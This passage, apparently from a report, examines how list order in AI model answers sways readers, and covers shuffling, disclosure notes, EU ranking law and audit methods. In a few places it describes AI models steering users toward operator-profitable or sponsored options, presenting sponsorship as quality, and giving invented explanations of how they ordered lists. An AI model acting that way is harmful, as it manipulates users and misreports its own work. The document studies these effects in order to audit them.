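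| Second | 61.5% | 19.6% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| Third | 58.1% | 19.8% | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 55.8% | 19.3% | 10.6% | 4.1% |

On average, the four browsers' shares were 3.5 points higher in first place than in the other three places, close to the bonus in the million-reader example. Chrome lost 7.1 points between first and fourth place, even though about 97% of people in the comparison group had heard of it. That was only 11% of its share, while the pre-set browsers lost 38% of theirs.

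Being listed first added an average of 5.3 points on the phone, which listed the browsers from top to bottom, and 1.7 points on the computer, which showed them in rows. Layout is a likely reason for the difference, but the devices also differed in screen size and pre-set browser. If layout is the cause, shuffling would matter more for an assistant's vertical list than for a row of product cards.

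Participants also said which browser they expected to be using in six months. The differences between places were almost as large in these answers, but participants gave them minutes after choosing, and nobody checked which browser they used later.

Randomising the order did not remove other influences. In one version, people had to click on the pre-set browser before they saw the choice screen, and that browser's share rose from 11% to 19%. This increase was larger than any browser gained by moving from fourth place to first.

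Mozilla, which makes Firefox, paid for the study. It suggests that regulators could bar the browsers of operating-system and device makers from the top place and shuffle the others. Among the leading four, Firefox would then come first half the time instead of a quarter. Based on the figures in the table, this would raise its share by about 0.9 points. The proposal departs from the premise that all browsers have an equal claim to first place, since it uses that place to offset the advantages that pre-installed browsers already have. A regulator might accept that reasoning, but it supports handicapping some browsers rather than giving them all an equal chance.

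The Digital Markets Act brought choice screens back to the European Union in March 2024, requiring them on iPhones and Android phones. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared Firefox use in EU countries with use elsewhere. From the fifteenth month on, the requirement had raised Firefox use by about 113% on iPhones and 12% on Android. The researchers attribute the larger effect on iPhones to exposure, because Apple showed the screen to existing users while Android showed it mainly on new phones.

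These figures measure the effect of offering a choice, not of order, because no country had the same screen in a fixed order. They also cover only Firefox, and two of the authors work for Mozilla. A later version of Apple's screen is more relevant to order, because it made people go through the full list before choosing. The increase in Firefox use on iPhones grew from about 59% in the tenth month to 98% in the thirteenth, perhaps partly because of this version. But Apple also showed the screen to many people again and removed the option to postpone the choice, so the growth can't be attributed to reading the whole list.

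### What a shuffle can spoil

A random order puts the best of four phone plans last as often as first. If the assistant has good evidence that plan D is best, a shuffled list doesn't show this unless a label marks D as the recommendation. Without the label, readers who know little about phone plans are hurt most.

Shuffling also makes answers inconsistent. Two colleagues who ask the same question may see different plans first, and each may conclude that the assistant recommends the one at the top of their list. Someone who asks twice may think the recommendation has changed. The operator can prevent this second problem by giving each plan a random number for each user, storing the numbers and sorting by them every time. Each user then sees the existing plans in the same order, even when a new one is added. The sellers still share first place across users, but two colleagues may get different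 orders.

Some lists have to keep their sequence. The steps of a recipe need to stay in order, and an argument may make no sense before the one it builds on. *SurveyMan* lets the survey's author mark answers as ordered and group questions into numbered blocks. Questions can move around within a block, but each block comes before those with higher numbers.

An assistant could group three pros and three cons into two blocks and shuffle the points within each block. If the pros always come first, this allows 36 of the 720 possible orders, but it does little to solve the main problem because the cons still always come last. The assistant would have to shuffle the order of the blocks as well.

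Telling a language model to use a random order isn't enough, because it tends to put certain names first. Making its output more random would weaken that tendency but wouldn't make all 24 orders of four plans equally likely.

A separate program should therefore make the draw. The model can choose the plans and describe each one, and the program can then list them in random order. Drawing the order last also prevents the model from describing a plan more warmly because it will be first. The descriptions must then avoid phrases that depend on the order, such as "cheaper than the plan above".

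The Center for Civic Design distrusts computers for ballot draws because observers can't see how they work and can't repeat the result, so it prefers a bingo spinner or a lottery machine. An AI operator can't hold a physical draw for every chat, but it could draw one number in public each day and have a program calculate every order from it. Outsiders who had the program and the number could then repeat the calculation and get the same orders.

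### Shuffling only the near ties

A developer can keep most of the benefit of merit order by shuffling only the options that are nearly equal. Suppose the four plans cost the traveller €300, €302, €304 and €330 a year, and the assistant shuffles everything within €5 of the cheapest. The first three plans then appear in random order, and the €330 plan stays last.

Readers who take the first plan now pay €302 on average, €2 more than if the cheapest always came first. The 30,000 readers in a million who choose by position therefore pay an extra €60,000 a year in total, compared with an extra €270,000 if all four plans were shuffled. Each of the three cheaper sellers now gets about 10,000 of these readers, instead of one seller getting them all.

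Under the cut-off, a plan at €305 has the same chance of first place as the cheapest plan, at €300, while a plan at €306 has none. Sellers therefore have less reason to cut the last few euros from their prices. A weighted lottery, in which a plan's chances fall gradually as its price rises, would make the drop less abrupt, but it would be harder to explain to sellers and readers.

The developer should also compare each plan with the best one, rather than with the next one in the list. Otherwise plans at €300, €304, €308 and €312 would all count as tied, even though the first and last are €12 apart.

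Whoever sets the tolerance has some power over the result. An operator that owns the €330 plan could widen the tolerance to €30 and have its plan listed first a quarter of the time. Fixing the tolerance in advance, based on how much a reader could reasonably be asked to lose, is safer. When a model ranks plans by overall suitability, the developer can swap the input order and repeat the ranking. If the top-ranked plan changes, the ranking is too weak to justify a fixed first place. The model may still have a slight real preference, as in the tests that Yin and colleagues ran, but ignoring it usually does the reader little harm.

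The groups on the browser choice screens were not near ties in this sense. In 2009 the top group was at least clearly ahead of the rest, since its fifth browser had 3.8% of European use and all the smaller ones together had 0.45%. In Mozilla's top group for German phones, Chrome had 48.4% of the market and the fifth browser, Instabridge, had 0.9%. Grouping keeps a long list manageable, but it doesn't show that the browsers in a group have equal merit.

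### Randomness as a way to steer users

Another argument for randomness starts from the interests of the assistant's operator. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models an assistant with its own objective, such as profit or safety, guiding a user who doesn't yet know what each option is worth. The assistant knows how much it gains from each option but nothing about the user's preferences. It proposes one option at a time, and the user accepts if that option is worth at least as much to them as the average of the rest.

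Suppose the operator earns €10 from plan A, €5 from B, €4 from C and €1 from D. This traveller would value B at 3, D at 9, and A and C at 0. If the assistant proposes B first, the other three plans have an average value of (0 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 3, the same as B. The model breaks ties in the operator's favour, so the traveller takes B.

If the assistant opens with A, the traveller refuses it. The alternatives to B are then C and D, which average 4.5, so the traveller refuses B too and ends up with D. By always opening with its most profitable plan, the assistant earns €1 when it could have earned €5.

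In an article for Bocconi, his university, Banchio compares an assistant that always opens with the same proposal to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Some diners will agree and others will ignore him. The assistant does better if it varies its opening proposal, because it can't know which kind of user it has. With n options, the best random policy guarantees more than 1/(n − 1) of what an assistant that knew the user's preferences could earn, while a predictable policy may earn almost none of it.

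That policy gives the sellers unequal chances of having their plan proposed first, because the odds depend on what each plan earns for the operator. For the four plans above, the paper's formula gives A a 40% chance, B 32%, C 28% and D none. This traveller would like D best, but they get it only if the assistant doesn't open with B. If it opens with B, they accept a plan worth a third as much to them.

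The model also leaves out the readers whom the fairness argument is about, those who take the first option merely because it is first. Its users instead compare each proposal with the average of everything else. Banchio and colleagues consider one case closer to such readers, in which users know nothing about any hidden options and accept what they see. The operator's best policy in that case is to show only the most profitable option, with no randomness.

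## The case for telling readers how the list was ordered

A traveller who sees four phone plans listed in random order may assume the assistant recommends the first one. The developer could correct that assumption with a short note above the list. The note can give four kinds of information.

| What the note discloses | Example | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | "In alphabetical order" | Stop treating first place as a recommendation, and check the order |
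| The absence of a ranking | "In no particular order" | Stop treating first place as a recommendation |
| A warning about order effects | "People often favour the first option they see" | Read the last plan as carefully as the first |
| A commercial interest | "Plan A's seller paid for first place" | Give less weight to A's position, or look elsewhere |

Disclosing a rule can also make an order effect larger. If the note reads "cheapest calls from abroad first", more travellers may take the first plan. This helps them if they care about that standard.

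### Two arguments for disclosure

One argument for disclosure is that readers have a right to know. They can't see how a list was ordered, while the developer knows or can find out. If readers rely on a false belief that one line of text would correct, the developer should correct it, especially if the developer profits from the belief. The other argument is that disclosure leads fewer people to choose an option because of its position.

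The first argument can hold even when the second fails. A traveller who learns from the note that plan A's seller paid for first place may still choose A because it is good enough. The note hasn't changed the choice, but the traveller made it knowing a relevant fact.

Some people care how a list was ordered. After the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the researchers told participants which books were sponsored and let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar. In the group where the assistant had only put the sponsored book first, the share who kept their book fell by 3.2 percentage points, about a tenth of those who had kept it. But the researchers also told participants that the study was about manipulation by AI, which is more alarming than a note about order.

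The second argument depends on why people favour the first item, because a note does little for someone who stops at the first acceptable plan. In the earlier example, 340 of 4,000 travellers took whichever plan came first. If 30% of them read the note and half of those then compared all four plans, 51 of the 340 would stop choosing by position.

### Warnings on biased search results

The best evidence that warnings can work comes from research on search engines. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, had 3,600 people research David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in Britain's 2015 election. Everyone could open the same 30 results, but a third of the participants saw the pages favouring Cameron first, a third saw those favouring Miliband first, and a third saw the two kinds alternate.

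The researchers also randomly assigned people to see no warning, a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured, or that banner plus a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured.

| | No warning | Banner | Banner and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Approximate increase in percentage points | 20 | 11 | 7 |
| People who mentioned the bias | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
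| Increase among people who mentioned it | 67.9% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| Increase among everyone else | 36.8% | 23.6% | 13.3% |

The second row is an estimate. Equal numbers of people saw rankings favouring each candidate, so about half must have supported the favoured candidate at the start.

The banner and labels together cut the effect by almost two thirds, but they gave people much more than a general caution. The banner named the favoured candidate, and the labels showed that the other candidate's pages began at the sixteenth result. People who saw the labels clicked on that result more and spent more time on it, so the labels probably worked partly by changing what people read. Labels could do the same for twelve linked articles sorted by viewpoint, but not for four phone plans already on the screen.

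A general warning may do much less. Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ludolph and others, who warned people searching for information on vaccination that they might come across misleading claims. The warning had little or no effect on knowledge and attitudes unless it came with clear factual information. Telling readers that people favour the first option might not help much either, although the warning in that experiment was about false claims rather than order.

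Noticing a bias is not enough to resist it. Among people who saw no warning, those who mentioned the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest, even though they were more likely to click on lower results. They were a small group who had noticed it unprompted, so they may have differed from the others in ways that explain the larger shift. The researchers asked only whether anything about the results had bothered people, so they probably missed some who noticed the bias.

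Warnings can also make people overcorrect. More people abandoned the favoured candidate when they saw the banner and labels than when they saw no warning. If an assistant's first plan is the best, a warning might lead some readers to reject it because it is first.

Only the alternating order eliminated the overall advantage. Individual readers may still have been influenced by whichever page they opened first, but the ranking no longer favoured the same candidate for everyone. If a developer can change the order, doing so is likely to help more than warning readers about it.

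### A "Sponsored" label in a chat

In the book experiment, disclosure had less effect. When the assistant was actively promoting certain books, 61.2% of people chose a promoted book without disclosure, compared with 55.5% when they got a warning beforehand and each promoted book had a "Sponsored" label. The difference was not statistically significant, but the paper's standard errors are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from zero to about 12 points. The group with labels also took part two weeks after the other group, which slightly weakens the comparison.

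With labels, people's average accuracy at identifying the promoted books was still only 35.1%, compared with 17.9% without them. The low figure doesn't show that most people missed the labels, because the survey first asked whether they had perceived any bias or steering, and someone could see that a book was sponsored without concluding that the assistant was biased. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label identified the product but didn't help people recognise the assistant's arguments as persuasion. The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

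That is a problem for the right-to-know argument too, because a label does little for that right if readers don't understand what it implies or if the assistant explains it away in the next sentence. Readers can also overlook missing information about where an answer came from. In an experiment by Łajewska and colleagues, leaving out the source of a chat-style answer or giving an invalid one didn't lower people's confidence in the answer.

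However, the book experiment tested disclosure only alongside active persuasion, not where an option was simply listed first. A label might remove much of an advantage that comes from position even if it has little effect on one that comes mostly from wording.

### "In no particular order"

A note that the list is unranked should help most when readers would otherwise take first place as a recommendation. Indirect evidence suggests that the first item would keep some of its advantage despite the note. Economists favoured the first paper in the National Bureau of Economic Research's unranked emails, and first place helps candidates in California's primaries even though officials draw the order in public. But many subscribers and voters may not have known how the order was chosen, so these cases don't show what a prominent note would do. Testing its effect would require showing readers the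 same shuffled lists with and without the note.

The phrase "in no particular order" can also be false. Six models asked for cordless drills consistently ranked DeWalt highest without being told to, and a list that nearly always starts with the same brand has a particular order. "We haven't ranked these" would be more accurate, and "in random order" would be accurate only if a program had shuffled the list.

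### What EU law requires

Three main sets of European Union rules already require some services to explain their rankings, but the rules were written mainly for search engines and marketplaces.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), usually called the Platform-to-Business Regulation, protects companies that reach customers through online services. Article 5 requires search engines to set out the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance, as Search Engine Land's *New EU regulations compel more transparency for search rankings* reports. Article 5 also covers online intermediation services, such as marketplaces.

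Whether the rule covers a chat assistant depends on how the assistant works. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, examines the regulation's definitions, which the EU's Digital Markets Act borrows. An assistant that answers without using online sources may not count as a search engine. A shopping agent may not count as an intermediation service, because it can buy from a retailer's website without a contract with the retailer. The rule could therefore cover an assistant when it searches the web but not when it lists phone plans from memory.

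The Omnibus Directive of 2019 added similar duties towards consumers. A service that lets people search for products from different sellers has to tell them the main ranking parameters, although search engines covered by the Platform-to-Business Regulation are exempt. An assistant that searches a catalogue of phone plans looks much like such a service, unlike one that lists the pros and cons of leaving a job, which isn't offering products.

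The consumer rules are stricter about payment. According to *Rules regarding the ranking of search results*, guidance from the Dutch consumer and markets regulator ACM, concealing that a business has paid for a higher position is misleading in all circumstances. This rule is meant to reveal facts such as a seller's payment for first place in a list of phone plans.

The Digital Services Act has transparency rules for advertising (Article 26) and for recommender systems (Article 27), the software that selects or ranks what users see. Both articles apply to online platforms, which store material from users and share it with the public. They don't clearly cover a private answer written by a model. An assistant built into a marketplace is more likely to be covered, since it may help rank the marketplace's listings.

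Even where these rules apply, a general description of the ranking may be enough to comply. The traveller could learn from it that price and relevance affect the order, but not why plan A is first in this answer.

The rules may soon change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a plan to simplify digital law, would repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation, and a compromise text that the Council's presidency circulated in June 2026 still included the repeal. In November 2026 the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would turn the directive that contains the consumer ranking rules into a regulation while keeping its substance.

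The new act would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban would cover every trader with an online interface, while the similar ban in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. A company that sells phone plans through its own assistant would therefore find it harder to argue that its kind of business is exempt. But regulators would still have to decide whether an unexplained order is deceptive. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal.

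### Whether the note is true

A language model can give a convincing reason for an order that had another cause. In the mutual-fund experiment, for example, swapping the columns of data often changed which version of a fund came first. Suppose a model had explained one of those answers by saying it ranked a version first because of its lower fees. The fees might well be lower, but that version would have come second if the columns had been swapped.

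Asking the model to be honest about how it ordered a list doesn't ensure a correct explanation, because the model may have no reliable way to detect how its input influenced the order. Readers can't always catch a wrong explanation either. They can't check "best for you" without doing their own comparison, and they can't tell from a single list whether a program drew the order at random.

A disclosure is reliable only when the developer builds the sorting rule into the system. A separate program can set the order, as it can for a random draw, and add the note "sorted by monthly price". If two prices are missing, the program can place those plans at the end and change the note. A developer who leaves the order to the model can still truthfully write "our AI chose this order, and it may not reflect quality". That note is less useful than one that states a rule, but better than one that invents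 a reason.

A true note can also leave out what matters most. "Sorted by roaming cost" may be correct even if the operator chose that rule because its own plan does well on it, so the operator would have to disclose both the rule and its interest in the plan. And readers can't learn from "alphabetical order" how the assistant chose these four plans over the others.

### Letting the reader choose the order

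An assistant can let the reader re-sort the list instead of explaining its order. A traveller who sorts the plans by monthly price and then by the cost of calls from abroad may see a different plan at the top each time. This gives plans C and D a chance to be first and shows that "best" depends on the standard. It is also a kind of disclosure, because a button marked "price" shows which rule is in use.

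Letting readers re-sort the list has the same weakness as a note, since people who take the first acceptable plan are probably the least likely to use it. The default order still decides what they choose. And if every sorting option favors the operator's own plan, re-sorting won't reveal the bias.

Asking for the reader's criteria first avoids part of this problem. The assistant could ask whether the traveller cares most about the monthly price, calls from abroad or data, and sort the plans by the answer. Even someone who just takes the first plan then gets one that does well on their own criterion. But the question is itself a list, so people could be more likely to choose "monthly price" if it comes first. An open question like "What matters most to you in a phone plan?" avoids that, but is harder to answer for someone who knows little about phone plans. Any extra question is also a nuisance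 to someone who only wants a quick suggestion.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require some control of this kind for software that makes purchases. According to Dolejš's Czech trade article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, companies would have to give consumers clear tools for setting the software's parameters. Consumers could also choose to approve every contract, only certain kinds, or none. The rules would cover software that can decide and act with legal effect, even if the user approves each purchase. They would probably cover an assistant that signs the traveller up for a plan, but might not cover one that only lists four plans.

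## How to audit an assistant's ordering

A note such as "in random order" helps readers only if it is true. Someone outside the company can often check by asking the assistant for the same list a few hundred times. An audit can cover three questions, and each needs different evidence:

- Does the assistant follow its stated rule? The auditor compares its lists with the rule.
- Does its order favour some items without a good reason? The auditor counts how often equally good items come first.
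- Does the order change what readers choose or believe? The auditor has to run an experiment with readers.

An assistant can do well on one audit question and badly on another. For example, if it says it lists phone plans alphabetically and does so, it follows its stated rule but still puts plan A first every time.

### Checking a fixed rule

To check whether lists are in alphabetical or price order, the auditor sorts each one again and counts how many change. This is easy once everyone agrees on the rule, but the outcome of a court case over ballot order in Compton, California, depended partly on what the rule was.

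For the first round of Compton's 2001 election, the state drew a random alphabet to order the candidates' names. The city clerk used it again for the runoff, so the ballot listed Eric Perrodin above the mayor, Omar Bradley. Perrodin won by 5,472 votes to 5,191. Bradley sued, and the trial court agreed that the runoff had needed a different alphabet, which would have listed him first. The court moved 306 votes from Perrodin to Bradley and declared Bradley the winner.

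An appeal court reversed this ruling. In *Bradley v. Perrodin* (2003), Justice Ortega explained that a runoff is the second round of a single election, so the clerk could use the same alphabet in both rounds and had listed the names for mayor in the correct order.

In a council race, the clerk had mistakenly listed Leslie Irving above Melanie Andrews, although A came before I under either alphabet. Anyone who compared the ballot with the alphabet before election day could have caught the error. After the election, there was no good remedy. The trial court gave Andrews 295 of Irving's votes, but the appeal court ruled that judges can't reassign legal votes because of a clerical error. The appeal court still removed Irving, for unrelated election offences.

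California has since made the rule clearer. In 2019 the state sent Compton a separate alphabet for its runoff, Fields (2019) told the city in *June 4, 2019, General Municipal Election*. Section 13113 of the California Elections Code also requires local officials to confirm in writing that they have received the results of a draw. An assistant's operator could likewise write down whether "alphabetical" means by company or by plan name, and check some lists before release.

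### Checking a random order

Any single order could have come from a fair shuffle, so the auditor needs to check many lists for uneven ordering. For example, Microsoft's 2010 browser choice screen was supposed to shuffle the five leading browsers each time it appeared, as IT World Canada reported, but the Slovak technology site DSL.sk noticed that the order was uneven.

For *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle*, Rob Weir (2010) ran the screen's code 10,000 times in Internet Explorer and again in Firefox. In a fair shuffle, every figure in this table would be about 20%.

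| Browser listed | First, run in Internet Explorer | Last, run in Internet Explorer | First, run in Firefox | Last, run in Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | 13.0% | 50.3% | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| Firefox | 21.0% | 12.5% | 24.9% | 6.2% |
| Opera | 21.3% | 25.4% | 16.1% | 12.0% |
| Chrome | 26.0% | 5.7% | 9.5% | 22.7% |
| Safari | 18.7% | 6.1% | 24.6% | 53.2% |

The fault was in how the code shuffled. A sorting program orders items by comparing them two at a time, and it relies on consistent results. If A goes before B and B before C, A has to go before C. Microsoft's code decided each comparison at random, so the final order depended on how each browser's sorting program worked. Weir considered this a beginner's mistake rather than a trick.

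He then tried a standard method, the Fisher–Yates shuffle, which randomly picks one of the five browsers for one position, one of the remaining four for the next, and so on. Each browser then appeared in each position between 19.1% and 20.9% of the time. Kobie reported in *Microsoft tweaks browser ballot* that Microsoft had confirmed changing its algorithm.

It is worth recording which option appears in every position, and testing on every kind of device or app the operator supports. In Internet Explorer, Microsoft's browser came first less often than it should have, and an auditor who checked only whether Microsoft was putting its own browser first would have missed that fault. An even table doesn't prove that the order is random, because a fixed rotation also produces one. If the order is a fixed rotation, the note should say "rotated".

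The auditor should also ask whether a separate program makes the draw, because language models are bad at choosing at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random number from 1 to 10, and it picked 7 in 97% of the calls. When they asked it for a coin flip, it answered heads 85% of the time. Models from five other families also picked certain numbers too often.

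### Collecting the lists

The second question, whether the order favours some items without a good reason, takes more preparation. For the four phone plans, an audit could go like this:

1. Write four plans with equal claims to first place, for example with the same price and data allowance and equally good extras. Attach each brand name to each description equally often.
2. Give the assistant the plans in several balanced orders, such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB.
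3. Ask in several wordings and in more than one language, since a model's position bias can be much larger in one language than in another.
4. Repeat each request in a fresh session, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
5. Record the place of every plan in every answer, and mark the plans that are missing.

Four orders, five wordings, two languages and ten repeats make 400 runs.

Rotating the names in the first step matters because a model's preference for certain names can partly hide its position bias. Yin and colleagues found this in Claude 3 Haiku, which strongly preferred certain applicants' names when it chose between CVs.

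For the second step, *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) uses eight orders for each question: the original, its reverse and six random ones. Every model gets the same orders. The paper doesn't treat the original order as the least biased, which is sensible because there is no particular reason to expect the order in which an auditor first typed the plans to be neutral.

For the fourth step, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a paper on auditing chatbots around elections, recommends a clean browser, a private window and a new conversation for each prompt. Collecting answers through a developer interface is faster, but the consumer app may have different instructions, search tools and layout, so some of the runs should come from the app.

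### Testing the counts

Suppose the 400 runs produce this table.

| Plan | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 148 | 102 | 82 | 68 |
| B | 96 | 108 | 104 | 92 |
| C | 84 | 98 | 106 | 112 |
| D | 72 | 92 | 108 | 128 |

If the assistant had no favourite, each plan would come first about 100 times. The chi-square test measures how far the counts are from that. For each plan, the auditor squares the difference from 100 and divides by 100, then adds the results:

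(48² + 4² + 16² + 28²) / 100 = 33.6

The test has three degrees of freedom because the fourth count follows from the other three. Chance alone would give a value above 7.81 5% of the time, and a value of 33.6 or higher about once in four million. Plan A came first in 37% of the runs, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The same test works for the whole table, with nine degrees of freedom and a threshold of 16.9, but the auditor has to multiply the total by 3/4 because each run fills all four places at once, which makes the counts depend on one another. Here the corrected total is 44.6.

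All of this assumes that the 400 answers are independent, but often they aren't. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the same invented person and asked it each survey question 50 times. In 57% of cases, it gave the same answer every time. If the assistant answered all ten repeats of each prompt identically, the audit would contain only 40 independent answers. The same proportions would then give a chi-square of 3.36, well below the threshold. Adding wordings is therefore more useful than adding repeats, and the analysis should treat repeats of one prompt as a group.

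The auditor should also count the 400 answers by each plan's place in the prompt. If plan A comes first in the answers wherever it appeared in the prompt, the assistant seems to favour the brand. If the plan at the top of the prompt tends to come first in the answers, whichever plan it is, the assistant is carrying over the order of its input. The remedies differ, because shuffling the input would spread the advantage of position among the sellers but wouldn't remove an advantage that comes from the brand.

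### Showing that a bias is small

A result below the threshold doesn't show that the order is fair, because the audit may have been too small to detect an effect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) addresses this problem with a second, larger test. In the first, shuffling the answer choices on 77 questions from the American law school admission test made no significant difference to any model, but a sample that small could have missed a moderate effect. The second used 1,037 questions and an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a limit set in advance. For GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the data ruled out differences of more than two percentage points in every section of the exam.

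An auditor needs about 4,000 independent runs to have an 80% chance of showing that a plan's share of first places is within two percentage points of 25%, even if the true share is exactly 25%.

An average can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested models that choose a category for an image. For the specialised models with downloadable weights, shuffling the categories changed average accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Yet these models gave the same answer in all three random orders for only 66% to 80% of the images. An audit should report how often answers change when the order changes, alongside how often they change when the auditor repeats an identical prompt.

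### Inclusion and merit

When the assistant chooses the plans itself, the auditor needs a list of candidates from a source other than its answers. Malthouse and colleagues built theirs mainly from market data, so they could see that Craftsman drills were missing from the answers.

How often a brand appears and where it ranks need separate figures. On that study's prominence score, where second place counts half as much as first, a brand that comes first in half the lists and is missing from the rest scores 0.5, and so does one that comes second in every list. The score therefore doesn't show that the first brand's problem is inclusion and the second's is order. Average place is also misleading, because it usually leaves out the lists in which the brand is missing.

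Missing plans also change a plan's fair share of first places. If plan D appears in only 200 of 400 four-plan lists, its benchmark is 50 first places rather than 100.

Real plans are seldom equally good, so the plan listed first may deserve its place. The auditor can test this by swapping the plans' merits. Suppose plan A costs €300 a year, plan D costs €330, and the assistant lists A first. The auditor swaps the two prices and asks again. If D now comes first, the assistant is following price, but if A stays first, something else about it is responsible. When the assistant says it orders options by how well they suit the user, the auditor can invent users whose best option is known, as the Dutch data protection authority did with fictitious voters.

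A table of results by position can be very misleading unless the same options are also tested in swapped positions. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026), a model received a draft solution and four candidate answers to each maths problem. It was right on 73% of the problems whose correct answer came first and 49% of those whose correct answer came third. But these were different problems, and the second group may have been harder. The paper acknowledges this and reports a further test that reordered the candidates within each of 97 problems. The average differences were small, although some individual answers changed.

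### Auditing pros and cons

Pros and cons are harder to audit because the assistant writes them itself. An auditor can reverse the question, asking "Should I leave my job?" in half the sessions and "Should I stay in my job?" in the other half. If the assistant always lists pros first, the case for leaving will come first in one version and last in the other. If the case for leaving comes first in both, the assistant's ordering favours leaving.

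A second method is to keep the question the same and change the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote 60 opening messages, one for each of two opposite leanings on 30 decisions, and sent them to 54 models from eight companies, in addition to the chatbots in their experiment. They measured how far the replies supported the user, but the same messages would work for auditing order. The auditor would record which side comes first, which comes last and how many arguments each side gets, since a side with fewer arguments can lose regardless of its position.

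Someone has to decide which side each argument supports. A language model can do most of this, as it did for Conlon and Schwardmann, who compared its ratings with those of human assistants. The auditor should shuffle the arguments before the model sees them, because the model's position bias could otherwise affect its ratings.

### Auditing sources

Assistants usually cite sources in the order of the claims they support, so a newspaper may come first only because it supports the first sentence. The auditor can remove this influence by giving the assistant four articles that report the same fact and asking about that fact alone. They can then reorder the articles in the input to test for position bias, and swap the publishers' names between articles to test for a preference among publishers.

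When an assistant searches the web, the auditor can't control what the assistant reads but can save the pages it cites. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) describes a commercial service that stores every cited address for each prompt, assistant and run. In the service's data, ranked lists of the "best" products made up about 21% of citations. An auditor should compare the order in such lists with the order in the assistant's answer, because the assistant may be repeating someone else's ranking.

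The service sells this kind of measurement. When a query fails, it reuses the earlier result and flags it. An audit should leave the failed result blank, because reusing the earlier one will make the assistant look more consistent than it is.

"First source" also needs a definition. It could mean the first link in the text or the top item in a sidebar, and the two may differ in the same answer.

### Testing the effect on readers

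An audit of an assistant's outputs cannot show what readers do with them. When Conlon and Schwardmann described their experiment to 249 researchers, 82% wrongly predicted that talking to a chatbot would push people's choices further towards their initial leaning. On average, the chats moved people's choices away from it.

Results from other settings aren't a safe substitute either. The trial court in Compton based its figure of 306 votes on expert testimony that being listed first had gained candidates 3.32% on average in Ohio. Moving 141 votes, or 1.3% of those cast, would have changed the winner, so the outcome depended on the size of the effect in this one contest. Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen point out in *How Much is Enough?* (2005) that the Ohio effects varied widely, with order making a significant difference in 72% of races in one county and 20% in another. Two of these three researchers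 had worked for the city in the case, but the figures come from the Ohio study itself.

In a reader trial, a program randomly assigns each person an order and keeps the rest of the answer the same. The outcome should be a real choice, such as the plan someone signs up for. If that isn't possible, participants can receive what they choose, as people expected to in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. For the pros and cons of leaving a job, the outcome could be a decision or a rating of how inclined the person is to leave.

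The auditor also has to decide in advance how many people to recruit. To compare a plan's share under two orders, with a 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares.

| Plan's share rises from 25% to | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 28% | About 3,400 |
| 30% | About 1,250 |
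| 35% | About 330 |

Halving the difference you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of people you need. A trial with 400 people in each group could easily miss a gain of three points. The book experiment's comparison of chat with ordinary search was also too small. It would have needed about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the 4.4 points it observed.

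An audit needs fewer people if each reader gets the four plans in a random order. If order makes no difference, readers should choose whichever plan is listed first 25% of the time. The auditor knows this figure in advance, so doesn't need a second group to estimate it. Detecting 28% against a known 25% takes about 1,700 people in total. The book experiment used the same logic. However, this design measures the average advantage of first place, so it can't show whether plan A gains more from it than plan D.

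An operator can run such a trial on its own users, ideally with plans that are nearly tied, so that nobody loses much by seeing a random order. Outsiders usually have to recruit people and build an imitation of the app.

### Simulated readers

Having a language model play the readers is much cheaper, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. The model imitated buyers well, but less well people who didn't buy. Among these non-buyers, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest hardly reduced this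 difference between buyers and non-buyers.

Order effects may depend on people losing interest partway through, since someone who stops after plan A never compares it with the rest. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found a large gap between simulated and real participants, and lists satisficing among the human habits that undermine conclusions drawn from simulations alone.

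Simulated answers can look realistic and still lead to a wrong estimate of an effect. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, older models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as the predictions of simple statistical models were. But the language models' estimates of how much the messages changed people's answers were off by about nine points on a 100-point scale, twice the error of the simple models. An error that large would hide an order effect of three points.

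A simulated reader also has its own position bias, so if it picks the first plan, the auditor may have learned only about the model. Simulations can help find confusing instructions before a trial, but they can't replace the trial's results.

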